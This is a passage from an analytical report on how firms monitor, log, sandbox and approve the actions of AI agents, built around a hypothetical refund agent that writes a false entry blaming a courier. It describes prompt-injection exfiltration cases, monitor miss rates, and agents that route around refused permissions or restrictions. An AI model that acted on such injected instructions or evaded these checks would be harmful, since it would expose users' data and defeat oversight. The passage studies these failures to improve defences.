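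These figures are probably too high for firms in general. People who answer a LangChain survey are likely to know LangChain's products. In this survey, 63% of respondents worked at technology companies, and 49% worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. The phrase "some form of observability" could also cover anything from a full trace to an error count. More than a fifth of respondents with agents in production had some observability but no step-level tracing, so they might know that a refund had failed but not at which step.

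LangChain sells tools for both observability and evaluation, so its commercial interest does less to explain the gap between them. A likelier reason is that tracing software produces records automatically once installed, whereas an evaluation requires someone to decide what a good result looks like. Among organisations that ran evaluations, 59.8% used human reviewers, who have to spend time on each case they review. The gap matters for oversight because the refund agent's trace could contain the false delivery claim for weeks without anyone checking whether it was true.

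The best independent check so far is Shi and DiFranzo's review of public documents. It found monitoring or traces in a smaller share of cases than LangChain's survey did, but a count of documents is hard to compare with a survey of firms.

### Is debugging the whole explanation?

LangChain's results show what respondents had adopted, but not why. Its own explanation is that teams need visibility into their agents to reliably debug failures, improve performance and build trust with people inside and outside the firm. How firms designed and used their tracing systems can help show how much each motive matters.

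Even at the start, finding faults was only one purpose of tracing. Sigelman and colleagues report that Dapper, Google's tracing system, was generally more useful for performance problems than for discovering faults. Google's search users were sensitive to delay, so a slow service could lose the firm business even when it gave the right answer. Traces can help firms improve both the quality and the speed of AI agents. In LangChain's survey, 32% of respondents named the quality of an agent's work as the main barrier to putting it into production, and 20% named slow responses.

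Dapper also helped Google track costs. Engineers used it to see which programs loaded shared storage most heavily, and they built a dashboard of the largest users of Google's long-distance network in under two weeks. Cost tracking is probably a stronger motive with agents, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill for tokens. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for several kinds of token. However, LangChain's respondents mentioned cost as a barrier less often than in earlier years. Half of the organisations in Grafana Labs' survey used monitoring tools to follow business figures, and 77% said that centralising their monitoring had saved time or money. These answers suggest that many firms now have reasons beyond fixing faults to keep monitoring, though they do not show why those firms started.

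Google also found security uses for Dapper only after adopting it. Dapper's designers had not expected anyone to use it to check whether programs were encrypting their communications, or whether those handling sensitive data were talking to systems they should have avoided. They came to think that such checks gave more assurance than reading the source code. Security may be a reason to adopt tracing from the start for agents that can move money or read private files. In LangChain's survey, 24.9% of respondents at companies with more than 2,000 employees cited security as a barrier to putting agents into production, second only to quality.

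Legal requirements do not explain the early tracing systems well. Dapper kept only one trace in every 1,024, which would not work for a firm that had to prove what happened to each transaction. Its users wanted traces to remain available for at least two weeks, which suits an engineer investigating a recent fault. Dapper also left out the content of messages by default, because some engineers had no right to see it. This omission is weaker evidence about motive than the sampling rate or the retention period, since privacy rules can lead a firm to omit content even when it keeps records for legal reasons.

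Sector rules could still explain some adoption among firms that run agents, since banks and hospitals had to keep certain logs long before agents existed. In LangChain's survey, 10% of respondents worked in financial services and 6% in healthcare. Even if all of them had adopted observability only because of a rule, about 87% of the remaining respondents would still have it. Rules in those two sectors therefore cannot explain most of the total, although some technology companies may face similar rules or expect new ones.

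Customers' demands are harder to rule out as a reason. A technology company that sells an agent to a bank may keep traces because the bank insists on it, but its answers in LangChain's survey would look the same as those of a company that keeps traces for its own engineers. A survey could separate these two reasons by comparing companies that sell to banks with similar companies that sell to consumers, and by asking each company which records it kept before its first large contract.

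The evidence is clearer that customers affect the form of monitoring software. Datadog, which sells such software, released a version of its OpenTelemetry collector in 2026 with encryption tested to a US government standard. According to its May newsletter, this lets customers meet the government's security requirements for cloud services while monitoring their regulated and unregulated systems in the same way. The requirement changed how the software protects data, but these customers could already use the same kind of monitoring in the rest of their business.

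## Can a log kept for debugging serve an overseer?

A month after the refund agent wrote "damaged in delivery", the courier notices the missing pay and asks the shop for the record. The shop keeps a trace of what its agent did, but six properties of the trace determine whether it helps the courier. For each property, an engineer can have good reasons to settle for less than an investigator needs.

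| Property | Typical debugging log | Audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A sample of runs, or whatever passes through the tracing code | Every action that matters |
| Content | Timings, token counts and tool names, with the text optional | Prompts, outputs, tool inputs and results, and reasoning where available |
| Retention | Days or weeks | As long as a harm might take to come to light |
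| Protection against alteration | Administrators can edit or delete entries | Any change is detectable |
| Attribution | A run number | The person or agent that acted, and whoever approved it |
| Access | The firm's own engineers | Outsiders with good reason, for the entries they need |

### Sampling and the missing run

Suppose an agent completes a million runs and its firm keeps the traces of a random 1%. A fault that affects 5,000 runs leaves about 50 traces, which is enough to debug it. If the agent does something harmful in 20 runs, the chance that the firm keeps at least one of those traces is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Someone would then have to spot it among 10,000 traces. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the firm would need to sample about 14% of its runs.

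This is head sampling, in which the software decides at the start of a run whether to record it. The decision takes little computation because it needs only the trace identifier and a percentage. But the software never creates spans for the runs it skips, as Honeycomb explains, so nobody can recover those spans later.

In tail sampling, the firm waits until a run has finished and then applies rules to the whole trace to decide whether to keep it. A typical rule keeps every trace that contains an error, and the firm also keeps a random share of the rest. The table below assumes that all 5,000 faulty runs raise errors and that none of the 20 harmful runs do.

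| Sampling rule | Traces kept | Faulty runs kept | Chance of keeping at least one harmful run | Chance of keeping the courier's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at random | 10,000 | About 50 | 18% | 1% |
| All errors, plus 1% of the rest | 14,950 | 5,000 | 18% | 1% |
| All errors, plus 10% of the rest | 104,500 | 5,000 | 88% | 10% |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

With the error rule, the engineer gets a hundred times as many faulty runs, but the rule doesn't help the courier, because every tool call in the courier's run succeeded. Even a model's refusal to continue may not count as an error. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a refusal arrives as a successful response and doesn't trigger an error event, so Anthropic gives refusals their own event type.

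A firm can write better rules for which traces to keep. If the shop had kept every run in which money moved, it would have the courier's trace. But someone has to foresee which actions might hurt outsiders, and a rule about payments would miss an agent that spread a false accusation by email. Tail sampling is also expensive at scale, because the sampler must store traces while it decides which to keep. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide for engineers, warns that this can take dozens or even hundreds of machines.

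Many firms that run agents don't need to sample their traces. OpenTelemetry suggests that services producing tens of small traces a second or fewer might avoid sampling, and a million runs a day is only about 12 a second. According to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* tells engineers to skip sampling when they trace agents. Agent traces can be bulky, so some firms will sample anyway to save money. For the others, the bigger problems are what each trace contains and how soon it is deleted.

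A firm that keeps every trace can still miss actions. LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product, accepts at most 25,000 steps per trace and rejects the rest, according to LangChain's *Usage and billing*. Claude Code does not pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so a script it launches may send no traces of its own.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design that records each action in a log before the action can go ahead. The log is append-only, so entries can be added but not changed. If an agent can act only through this checkpoint, it cannot act without leaving a record. The drawback for an engineer is that a fault in the logging system would stop the agent from issuing refunds. With ordinary tracing, the agent can usually keep working when logging fails, but the record is lost.

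### What the traces leave out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the text of prompts and answers opt-in because the text can be costly to store, regulations may restrict it, and a firm may want to control access to user data more tightly than access to timings. For live services with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and linking to it from the trace. This arrangement would also suit an investigator, but the firm has to build it.

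Other products have different defaults. Sentry's *Data Privacy* says that its agent-tracing software collects prompts, responses, and tool inputs and results unless the customer turns this off. Sentry's guide to tracing OpenAI agents adds that versions before 3.0 treated this text as personal data and left it out. OpenAI's kit for building agents also includes sensitive text in traces by default, according to its code on GitHub (2025). Claude Code comes with tracing off, and a firm that turns it on must change further settings to record prompts or tool inputs.

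A firm that opts in may still get only part of the text. When Claude Code logs the inputs to its tools, it shortens any value longer than 512 characters, so an investigator might see only the opening lines of a defamatory email. A separate setting saves complete requests and responses to files.

The model's written reasoning is harder to obtain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. The firm running the agent often has no access to that material. Two model providers examined in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) send the customer's application only an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning. Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking from its request and response logs, whatever the settings.

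*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system built for disputes over what an agent did. The system excludes the agent's reasoning because its form varies between models, it can expose private or proprietary information, and providers' contracts may forbid logging it. For each action, the system records what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the software version, and whether another agent had delegated the task.

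With those entries, an investigator could see that the customer wrote only that the coffee machine arrived broken, and that nothing the agent read blamed the delivery company. That would show that the agent had no basis for its entry blaming the company, but not why the agent wrote it.

### Which traces last

An overseer who asks for a log after a month may find that it has already been deleted. LangSmith keeps a new trace for 14 days unless the customer chooses otherwise, and its support staff cannot restore a deleted one, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists a default of 15 days for agents in production, with up to 90 days on some plans. Sentry cut its standard period for spans from 90 days to 30 in November 2025. Langfuse deletes nothing automatically by default, according to its *Data Retention* page. However, customers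 on its cheaper hosted plans can view only the last 30 or 90 days, and administrators on the more expensive plans can have traces deleted after as few as three days.

Engineers often lose little when a firm keeps traces only briefly. They may have fixed or replaced the faulty code within weeks, and the firm can keep summary figures such as error rates after it deletes the traces. Deleting traces also saves money and helps the firm comply with privacy laws that require it to erase personal data it no longer needs.

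Traces often last longer if someone has already looked at them. Splunk keeps raw traces for 8 days, or up to 13 months if an engineer has viewed them. Once someone has viewed an ordinary web trace, Datadog keeps it for as long as the customer has an account. LangChain aims to charge about a tenth as much for traces that "may not be interacted with meaningfully". This is a sensible way to price a debugging tool, but it means that harmful runs nobody spotted are among the first to be deleted.

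Customers can pay for longer retention. LangSmith's longer tier used to keep traces for 400 days, but on September 14, 2026, LangChain capped it at 180 days for new traces on its hosted service. A customer who needs traces for longer can export them or copy them into a dataset, which LangSmith keeps indefinitely, but has to do so before they expire, either manually or with an automated rule.

### How to make changes detectable

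Engineers need to be able to delete log entries, for example when one contains a password. The same ability would let the shop remove an embarrassing entry before the courier asked for it. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable.

It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 41 contains "damaged in delivery", entry 42 the refund and entry 43 the email. If someone rewrites entry 41, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the hash stored in entry 42, then the one in entry 43, and so on to the end of the log.

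Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the hash chain. Write-once storage makes this harder by preventing anyone from altering or deleting an entry until a set date. The firm can also regularly send the latest hash to another party, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. A rewritten chain would not match the hash that party holds. The other party doesn't need to see the log, so it learns nothing about the customers.

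Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain log revealed none of the changes. A hash chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those to the final entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. Grouping the entries into batches of 100, each with a combined hash, revealed those too. Only the outside copy revealed a fork, in which a firm keeps two internally consistent versions of its log and shows a different one to each side.

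The full system took about 48 millionths of a second to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. A million refund runs with ten events each would use about 5 gigabytes of storage and cost about $230 in fees on the low-fee blockchain. A firm that handles its disputes internally could skip the blockchain, since Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits.

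These figures come from a prototype tested mostly on synthetic events, and they exclude staff time, managing encryption keys and storing long prompts. Even so, computing costs alone seem too low to explain why a firm would go without tamper-evident logs. A likelier reason is that engineers who trust their own logs gain little from proving to others that the logs are unaltered.

A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries and omit actions. The chain would preserve the incorrect entry "damaged in delivery" just as it would a correct one, and an action that bypassed the recorder would leave no gap in the chain. Records from other firms can help reveal omissions. *NovaFabric* (2026), another proposal for tamper-evident agent records, cites work on receipts from the service that receives an agent's action. A receipt from the payment processor would reveal a refund missing from the shop's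 log.

### Whose action it was, and who may look

An engineer can fix most faults using a run number without a person's name, so a shared account, often the easiest kind to set up, is usually enough for debugging. An investigator also wants to know who gave the instruction and who approved the action.

Claude Code's logs can contain this information, depending on how people sign in. If a developer uses a Claude account, events include their email address and account number. If the firm connects with an API key, which is a password for software, events identify only the installation and the session unless the firm adds names. When staff use Claude in a shared channel, it works under the organisation's identity, so the log's user fields do not reliably show who asked. The logs do record whether a person or a standing setting allowed each tool call, which could be very important in deciding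 who was careless.

For stronger proof, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry the approver's cryptographic signature. When one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, they recommend a signed token specifying what the second agent may do.

Firms have little reason of their own to share their logs with outsiders. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) report in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that AI companies keep usage data private by default. Such data could reveal opportunities to competitors, and customers expect confidentiality. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud providers promise certain customers not to log their use of a model at all.

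Outside access to logs can be limited. Chan and colleagues distinguish between summary statistics, records without names and fully identifiable records. They suggest some parties could see everything, while others could run approved searches or request particular records for a compelling reason.

Encryption can enforce a limit like that. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. But the shop still holds the keys and the stored text, and could refuse to hand them over. The published hash would then help prove that a record had existed without revealing its content.

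### The case against recording everything

Complete records can cause harm. Customers may tell an agent about illnesses, debts or family disputes, and agents handle passwords and access keys. tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026) argues that hosted tracing services are easy targets for thieves because they gather all this text in one searchable place. The customers never chose the tracing company and may not know it has their messages. The longer records are kept, the more a thief could take. With steady traffic, a three-year archive holds about 78 times as many conversations as a 14-day one.

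A firm can redact the sensitive parts of a log. Sentry's default filters remove email addresses, card and bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and access tokens from AI conversations. They leave the rest readable for engineers, so a customer's description of an illness would remain. Mistral's *Data redaction* describes a best-effort mode that may miss unknown patterns, and a strict mode that erases most prompts and responses. Strict redaction would protect the customer better, but it could erase the message that proves the agent's entry was baseless.

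Encryption hides the text without destroying it. A thief who copies the store but not the keys can't read it, and the firm can later make a batch of records permanently unreadable by destroying its key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this would satisfy European privacy law. A weakness of their scheme is that anyone who obtains the key to a whole batch, for example through a subpoena, can read every event in it.

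Privacy is therefore a strong reason not to put full conversations in a tool that every engineer can search, but a weaker reason not to keep an encrypted record of the actions that moved money or changed someone's account.

Another objection is that nobody will read the records. Well-organised logs help once an investigator knows what to look for. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search of plain logs for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. A mature commercial tool would probably have done better than the plain logs.

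Finding harm that nobody has reported requires automated review, for example by a second model that scores each run. LangSmith offers this, and it keeps traces scored by new evaluators for longer unless the customer opts out. Anthropic leaves customers to detect unusual patterns in Claude Code's events with their own security or monitoring software.

Rare harms are difficult for any automated reviewer. If it catches 18 of the 20 harmful runs in a million and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs, staff will have about 1,018 runs to check, of which 18 are harmful. A firm that wants to find those 18 can manage that many checks. But if the firm deletes traces after 14 days, the reviewer can find only the kinds of harm that someone thought to look for in that time. The courier's complaint arrives after the traces are deleted, and it may be the first sign that the shop should have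 been checking delivery claims.

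## Which permission limits do firms keep, and when do they loosen them?

A permission limit acts before the refund agent writes its false entry, while a log helps the courier only afterward. A limit can also protect the shop's own money and data as well as other people's, so firms have good business reasons to set one. But limits slow agents down, and firms relax some of them once their agents make fewer mistakes.

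Most limits apply least privilege, a computer security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to look up one customer's order and pay out up to $100, so it shouldn't be able to read payroll records or delete accounts.

| Limit | How the shop could use it | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can look up stock records but not edit them | Accidental changes and deletions | The agent leaks or misreports what it reads |
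| Short-lived credentials | The agent's access key works for one customer's account and expires after the run | Use of a stolen or leftover key the next day | Misuse during the run |
| Wrapper interface | The agent calls a small "issue refund" program, which caps the amount and holds the real payment password | Refunds over the ceiling or to a stranger's card | A wrong refund under the ceiling |
| Sandbox | The agent runs code in a closed area with its own files and a short list of permitted websites | Damage to other systems, and uploads to unlisted sites | Damage inside the sandbox, and leaks through a permitted site |
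| Approval before a risky step | An employee confirms each refund over $100 | Mistakes the employee notices | Mistakes the employee misses |

A sandbox has to restrict both files and network traffic. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out any password files it can read, while an agent with open file access could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network. When Claude Code runs on the web, the user's password for the code repository stays outside the sandbox. The agent has a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a go-between program. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch, and then adds the real password.

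Limits like these work even when someone has fooled the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. Alongside ordinary setup steps, the instructions told Claude to read the employee's cloud access keys and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking access to the key file or blocking the outgoing message would have prevented this. A safeguard that checks whether the agent is following its user's wishes wouldn't have helped, because the instructions came from the user.

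Sandboxes can fail too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's servers because it can't function without them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox let the upload through because the address was permitted. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the credential issued for the current session.

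### What firms used in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the limits on working agents in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 in that group who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

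Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. When describing how they managed security, six teams mentioned read-only access, three mentioned sandboxes and one mentioned a wrapper interface. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

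These teams put correct output ahead of security, and got much of their security from limits that also made their agents more reliable. For example, one agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports, but only engineers can make the repairs. A wrong diagnosis then wastes an engineer's time but doesn't break anything. Such limits are only a partial alignment windfall, because read-only access doesn't stop leaks, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

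Only 29 respondents ranked their biggest challenges. Eleven (38%) put core technical performance first, five (17%) compliance and user trust, and one (3%) transparency and governance. Teams that ranked compliance low may have found it easy or had few rules to follow. The finding that 74% relied on human evaluation also comes from a small sample, of 31 respondents. Human evaluation here includes experts grading an agent's work during development, so the figure doesn't mean that people approved 74% of what agents did.

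Just over half of the agents served the firm's own employees. Interviewed teams often started with employees because mistakes had milder consequences and someone was nearby to correct them. This also protected people outside the firm, but the protection lasts only until the firm trusts the agent enough to let it deal with customers.

### Longer runs in 2026

A ten-step limit already looks dated for coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests users' habits were changing as well as the models' abilities.

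Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people loosening their control as an agent becomes more reliable, but it is only a correlation, and the data come from staff at the company that makes the agent.

Users also loosened approval as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they were still supervising the agent, but had switched from approving each action to intervening when something went wrong. Alternatively, they may have interrupted more because they had no other way to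 stop a bad action once approval was off. Interruption works only if the user notices the problem in time.

Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls made by other companies' agents that use its models, and that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls from the requests visible to it, so the estimates would miss any later review inside the customer's firm.

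In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking many Claude Code users to approve each action. New sessions on its individual and team plans now use "auto mode" by default, in which another model checks the agent's riskier actions (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three sets of code changes ready for review.

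### Why approval wears out

Anthropic's figures from before the change show that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, so the requests stopped few actions. Most were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were willing to refuse when they had something worth reading.

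To test how carefully people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers' own work was not at risk, so engineers guarding a live service might refuse more often. Testers who clicked quickly may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of fatigue.

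Some permission requests are hard to judge even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. A person who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether an action is recoverable. It also found that refusing a request may not prevent the action, because agents look for another way to do the same thing. After several refusals, one interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within the intended boundary.

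By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Where a firm's policy requires approval, people may therefore review far fewer actions than the policy suggests.

Developers take more care when a mistake would be serious. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers work. The developers set limits before a task, such as lists of things the agent must never delete, and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks. To save time, many checked the agent's plan or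 test results, or skimmed the changes, instead of reading all the code. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is sensible for the developer, but it means the amount of review depends on the consequences the developer can see.

### What replaces the approver

A sandbox lets a firm drop many approvals without giving the agent wider access. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," and it found that its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before actions that could affect only the sandbox. OpenAI also gives fewer approvals as the reason for the sandbox in its coding agent, Codex. Codex applies the sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode.

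Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new tool and any task that needs the wider network breaks the isolation. A sandbox can also prevent a firm from monitoring its agent. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where it ran. Their administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

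Auto mode handles actions that a sandbox would block or that have effects outside it. It allows file reading and edits within the project without a check. For most other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and, if it flags the action, reviews it at greater length. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

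In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed only six that they had refused.

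Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also excludes harm that users explicitly asked for. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

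### Does better reliability remove the need for review?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out how much human review a firm needs to reach a given level of reliability. The firm chooses a target, such as 95% of cases handled correctly. The agent attempts each case and gives a signal, such as a confidence score, of how likely its answer is to be right. Cases that score below a cut-off go to a person. The method finds the cheapest policy that meets the target and then tests it on new cases.

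If a share q of cases goes to review, the agent is right in a share a of the cases it handles alone, and reviewed cases come out right a share h of the time, then overall reliability is

R = (1 – q) × a + q × h.

If the firm picks cases for review at random, reaching a target Y requires

q = (Y – a) / (h – a).

With a target of 95%, and reviewers who get 98% of cases right, the need for review disappears quickly as the agent improves:

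| Agent's own success rate | Share of cases that need review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 94% | 25% |
| 95% or more | None |

An agent that can identify its doubtful answers requires less review than this. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Two systems had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other. If cases had been selected for review at random, with the same safety margin, people would have had to review about 48% for either system.

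The study assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right. That may be reasonable for a clinician who studies a patient's record, but not for someone clicking through permission requests.

A bigger problem for outsiders is that the basic method counts all failures equally. A refund that arrives a day late counts as much as a false entry that costs a courier a week's pay, and the false entry might not count at all if the shop records the run as a success. Firms can add a separate limit on severe failures under the method, but this is optional, and they decide which losses to include.

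Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 refunds a year and a person approves each one, at 50 cents per approval. An ordinary failure costs the shop $20. Ten runs a year also cause $20,000 of harm each to people outside the shop, and the shop ends up paying a tenth of that. Alert approvers catch half of both kinds of failure, while tired ones catch 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The table also includes a narrower check, where a person spends longer on the 5,000 refunds in which the agent blames an outsider. All ten harmful runs are among those 5,000 refunds, and the check catches 80% of the failures in that group.

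| Situation | Ordinary failures a year | Yearly cost of review | Value to the shop | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent, alert approvers | 10,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 | $200,000 |
| Better agent, alert approvers | 2,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Better agent, tired approvers | 2,000 | $50,000 | About $8,000 | About $33,000 |
| Better agent, careful check of 5,000 refunds | 2,000 | $25,000 | About $18,000 | About $162,000 |

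With the early agent, the shop pays for approval to protect itself, and outsiders benefit too. Once the agent improves, the shop gains by dropping approval, even though alert approvers would still benefit society more than they cost. If the approvers are tired, neither the shop nor society gains by keeping them. The careful check would be worth more than six times its cost, but the shop has no financial reason to pay for it.

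This argument depends on the ten harmful runs continuing after the ordinary failures become rarer. If both fell by four-fifths, alert approvers would be worth only $40,000 to everyone, less than they cost. Better models may well cause less harm of every kind, but a firm fixes the failures it hears about, and it may never hear from the courier. Anthropic also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions.

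Reliable agents also tend to get more access, so each remaining failure can do more damage. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. If an agent fails a tenth as often but each failure does twenty times the damage, the expected loss doubles. A firm will take that into account when it bears the loss itself.

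### Do sandboxes and narrow credentials protect outsiders?

People who favour dropping approvals can reply that a good sandbox protects outsiders better than a tired approver does, and for many harms they are right. A sandbox that stops an agent from uploading customer records protects those customers whether or not the firm cares about them, and it works as well on the thousandth run as on the first. An expired credential is useless to a thief even if nobody is watching. The testers refused so few dangerous commands that a firm probably makes outsiders safer by replacing routine approvals with strong limits like these.

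The courier is a harder case. The agent has permission to edit the order record, the refund is below the ceiling, and nothing leaves the shop's systems improperly. The agent could write "damaged in delivery" even in a perfect sandbox, with a credential that works only for that order and expires a minute later. Auto mode might not stop it either, because it mainly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, and the edit looks like an ordinary part of the refund the customer requested.

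A tighter wrapper interface could prevent the false entry. The order system would record "damaged in delivery" only if the agent attached a driver's report or a photograph of the damaged box, and would otherwise record the cause as unknown. But the shop would have to build this and handle cases where the evidence is missing, and couriers would get most of the benefit.

The customers in Vorwerck's account did keep some approvals that protect other people. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to others. Nuro's engineer checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, an engineer manually verifies each action on live infrastructure, and the company also sends its agents' tool calls through a proxy that narrows their permissions. Anthropic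 chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most. The approvals also cover mistakes that the firm would soon hear about, since a colleague who receives a bad message can complain to the sender, whereas a courier who can't see a shop's order records may not notice a mistake in them.

Firms could require approval for actions based on whom they affect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests permission rules based on everyday consequences, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. The shop could add a rule for entries that may reduce someone else's pay. The employee who approves those entries would need to see the customer's message beside the agent's claim that the delivery company broke the machine, because a request that showed only "Refund $80?"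 would give the employee no reason to refuse.

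## How far do undo and stop controls protect anyone besides the firm?

When a bad action gets past a firm's permission limits, the firm can try to undo the damage or stop the agent before it does more. Both controls save the firm money, so it has its own reasons to build them. But these controls do less for people the agent has already harmed.

### What a firm can restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, separates the information an agent has from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always roll back the information by cutting recent text from the agent's context, but whether it can reverse a change in the world depends on the action.

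Changes to files are the easiest to undo. A file checkpoint is a saved copy of a folder, and restoring it returns every file to its earlier state. Similarly, with versioned deployment, the firm keeps the previous release of a running program and switches back to it if the new one causes problems.

Databases are harder to restore because customers and staff keep changing them. A transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. If the refund agent crashes after changing the order record but before changing the accounts, the database discards the first change. To undo a completed transaction, the firm needs a backup or point-in-time recovery. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous history of changes and can rebuild the database as it stood at any second within a set window. Replit, whose AI agent builds apps for customers, gives each live database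 a seven-day window by default.

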